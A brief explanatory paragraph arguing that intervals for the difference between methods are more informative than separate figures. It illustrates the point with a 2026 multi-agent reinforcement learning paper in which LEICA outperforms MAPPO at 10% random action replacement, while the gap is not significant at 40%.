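An interval for the difference between two methods is more useful than separate figures for each. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports such intervals for its training method, LEICA, from eight seeds on each of five tasks. When each agent's action had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random one, LEICA won 32.0% of episodes in unfamiliar conditions and MAPPO won 18.4%, a difference of 13.6 percentage points (interval 7.8 to 19.4). At a 40% chance of replacement, both methods did badly and the difference was no longer significant. LEICA's advantage is therefore well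 supported at 10% but can't be assumed to hold under stronger interference.
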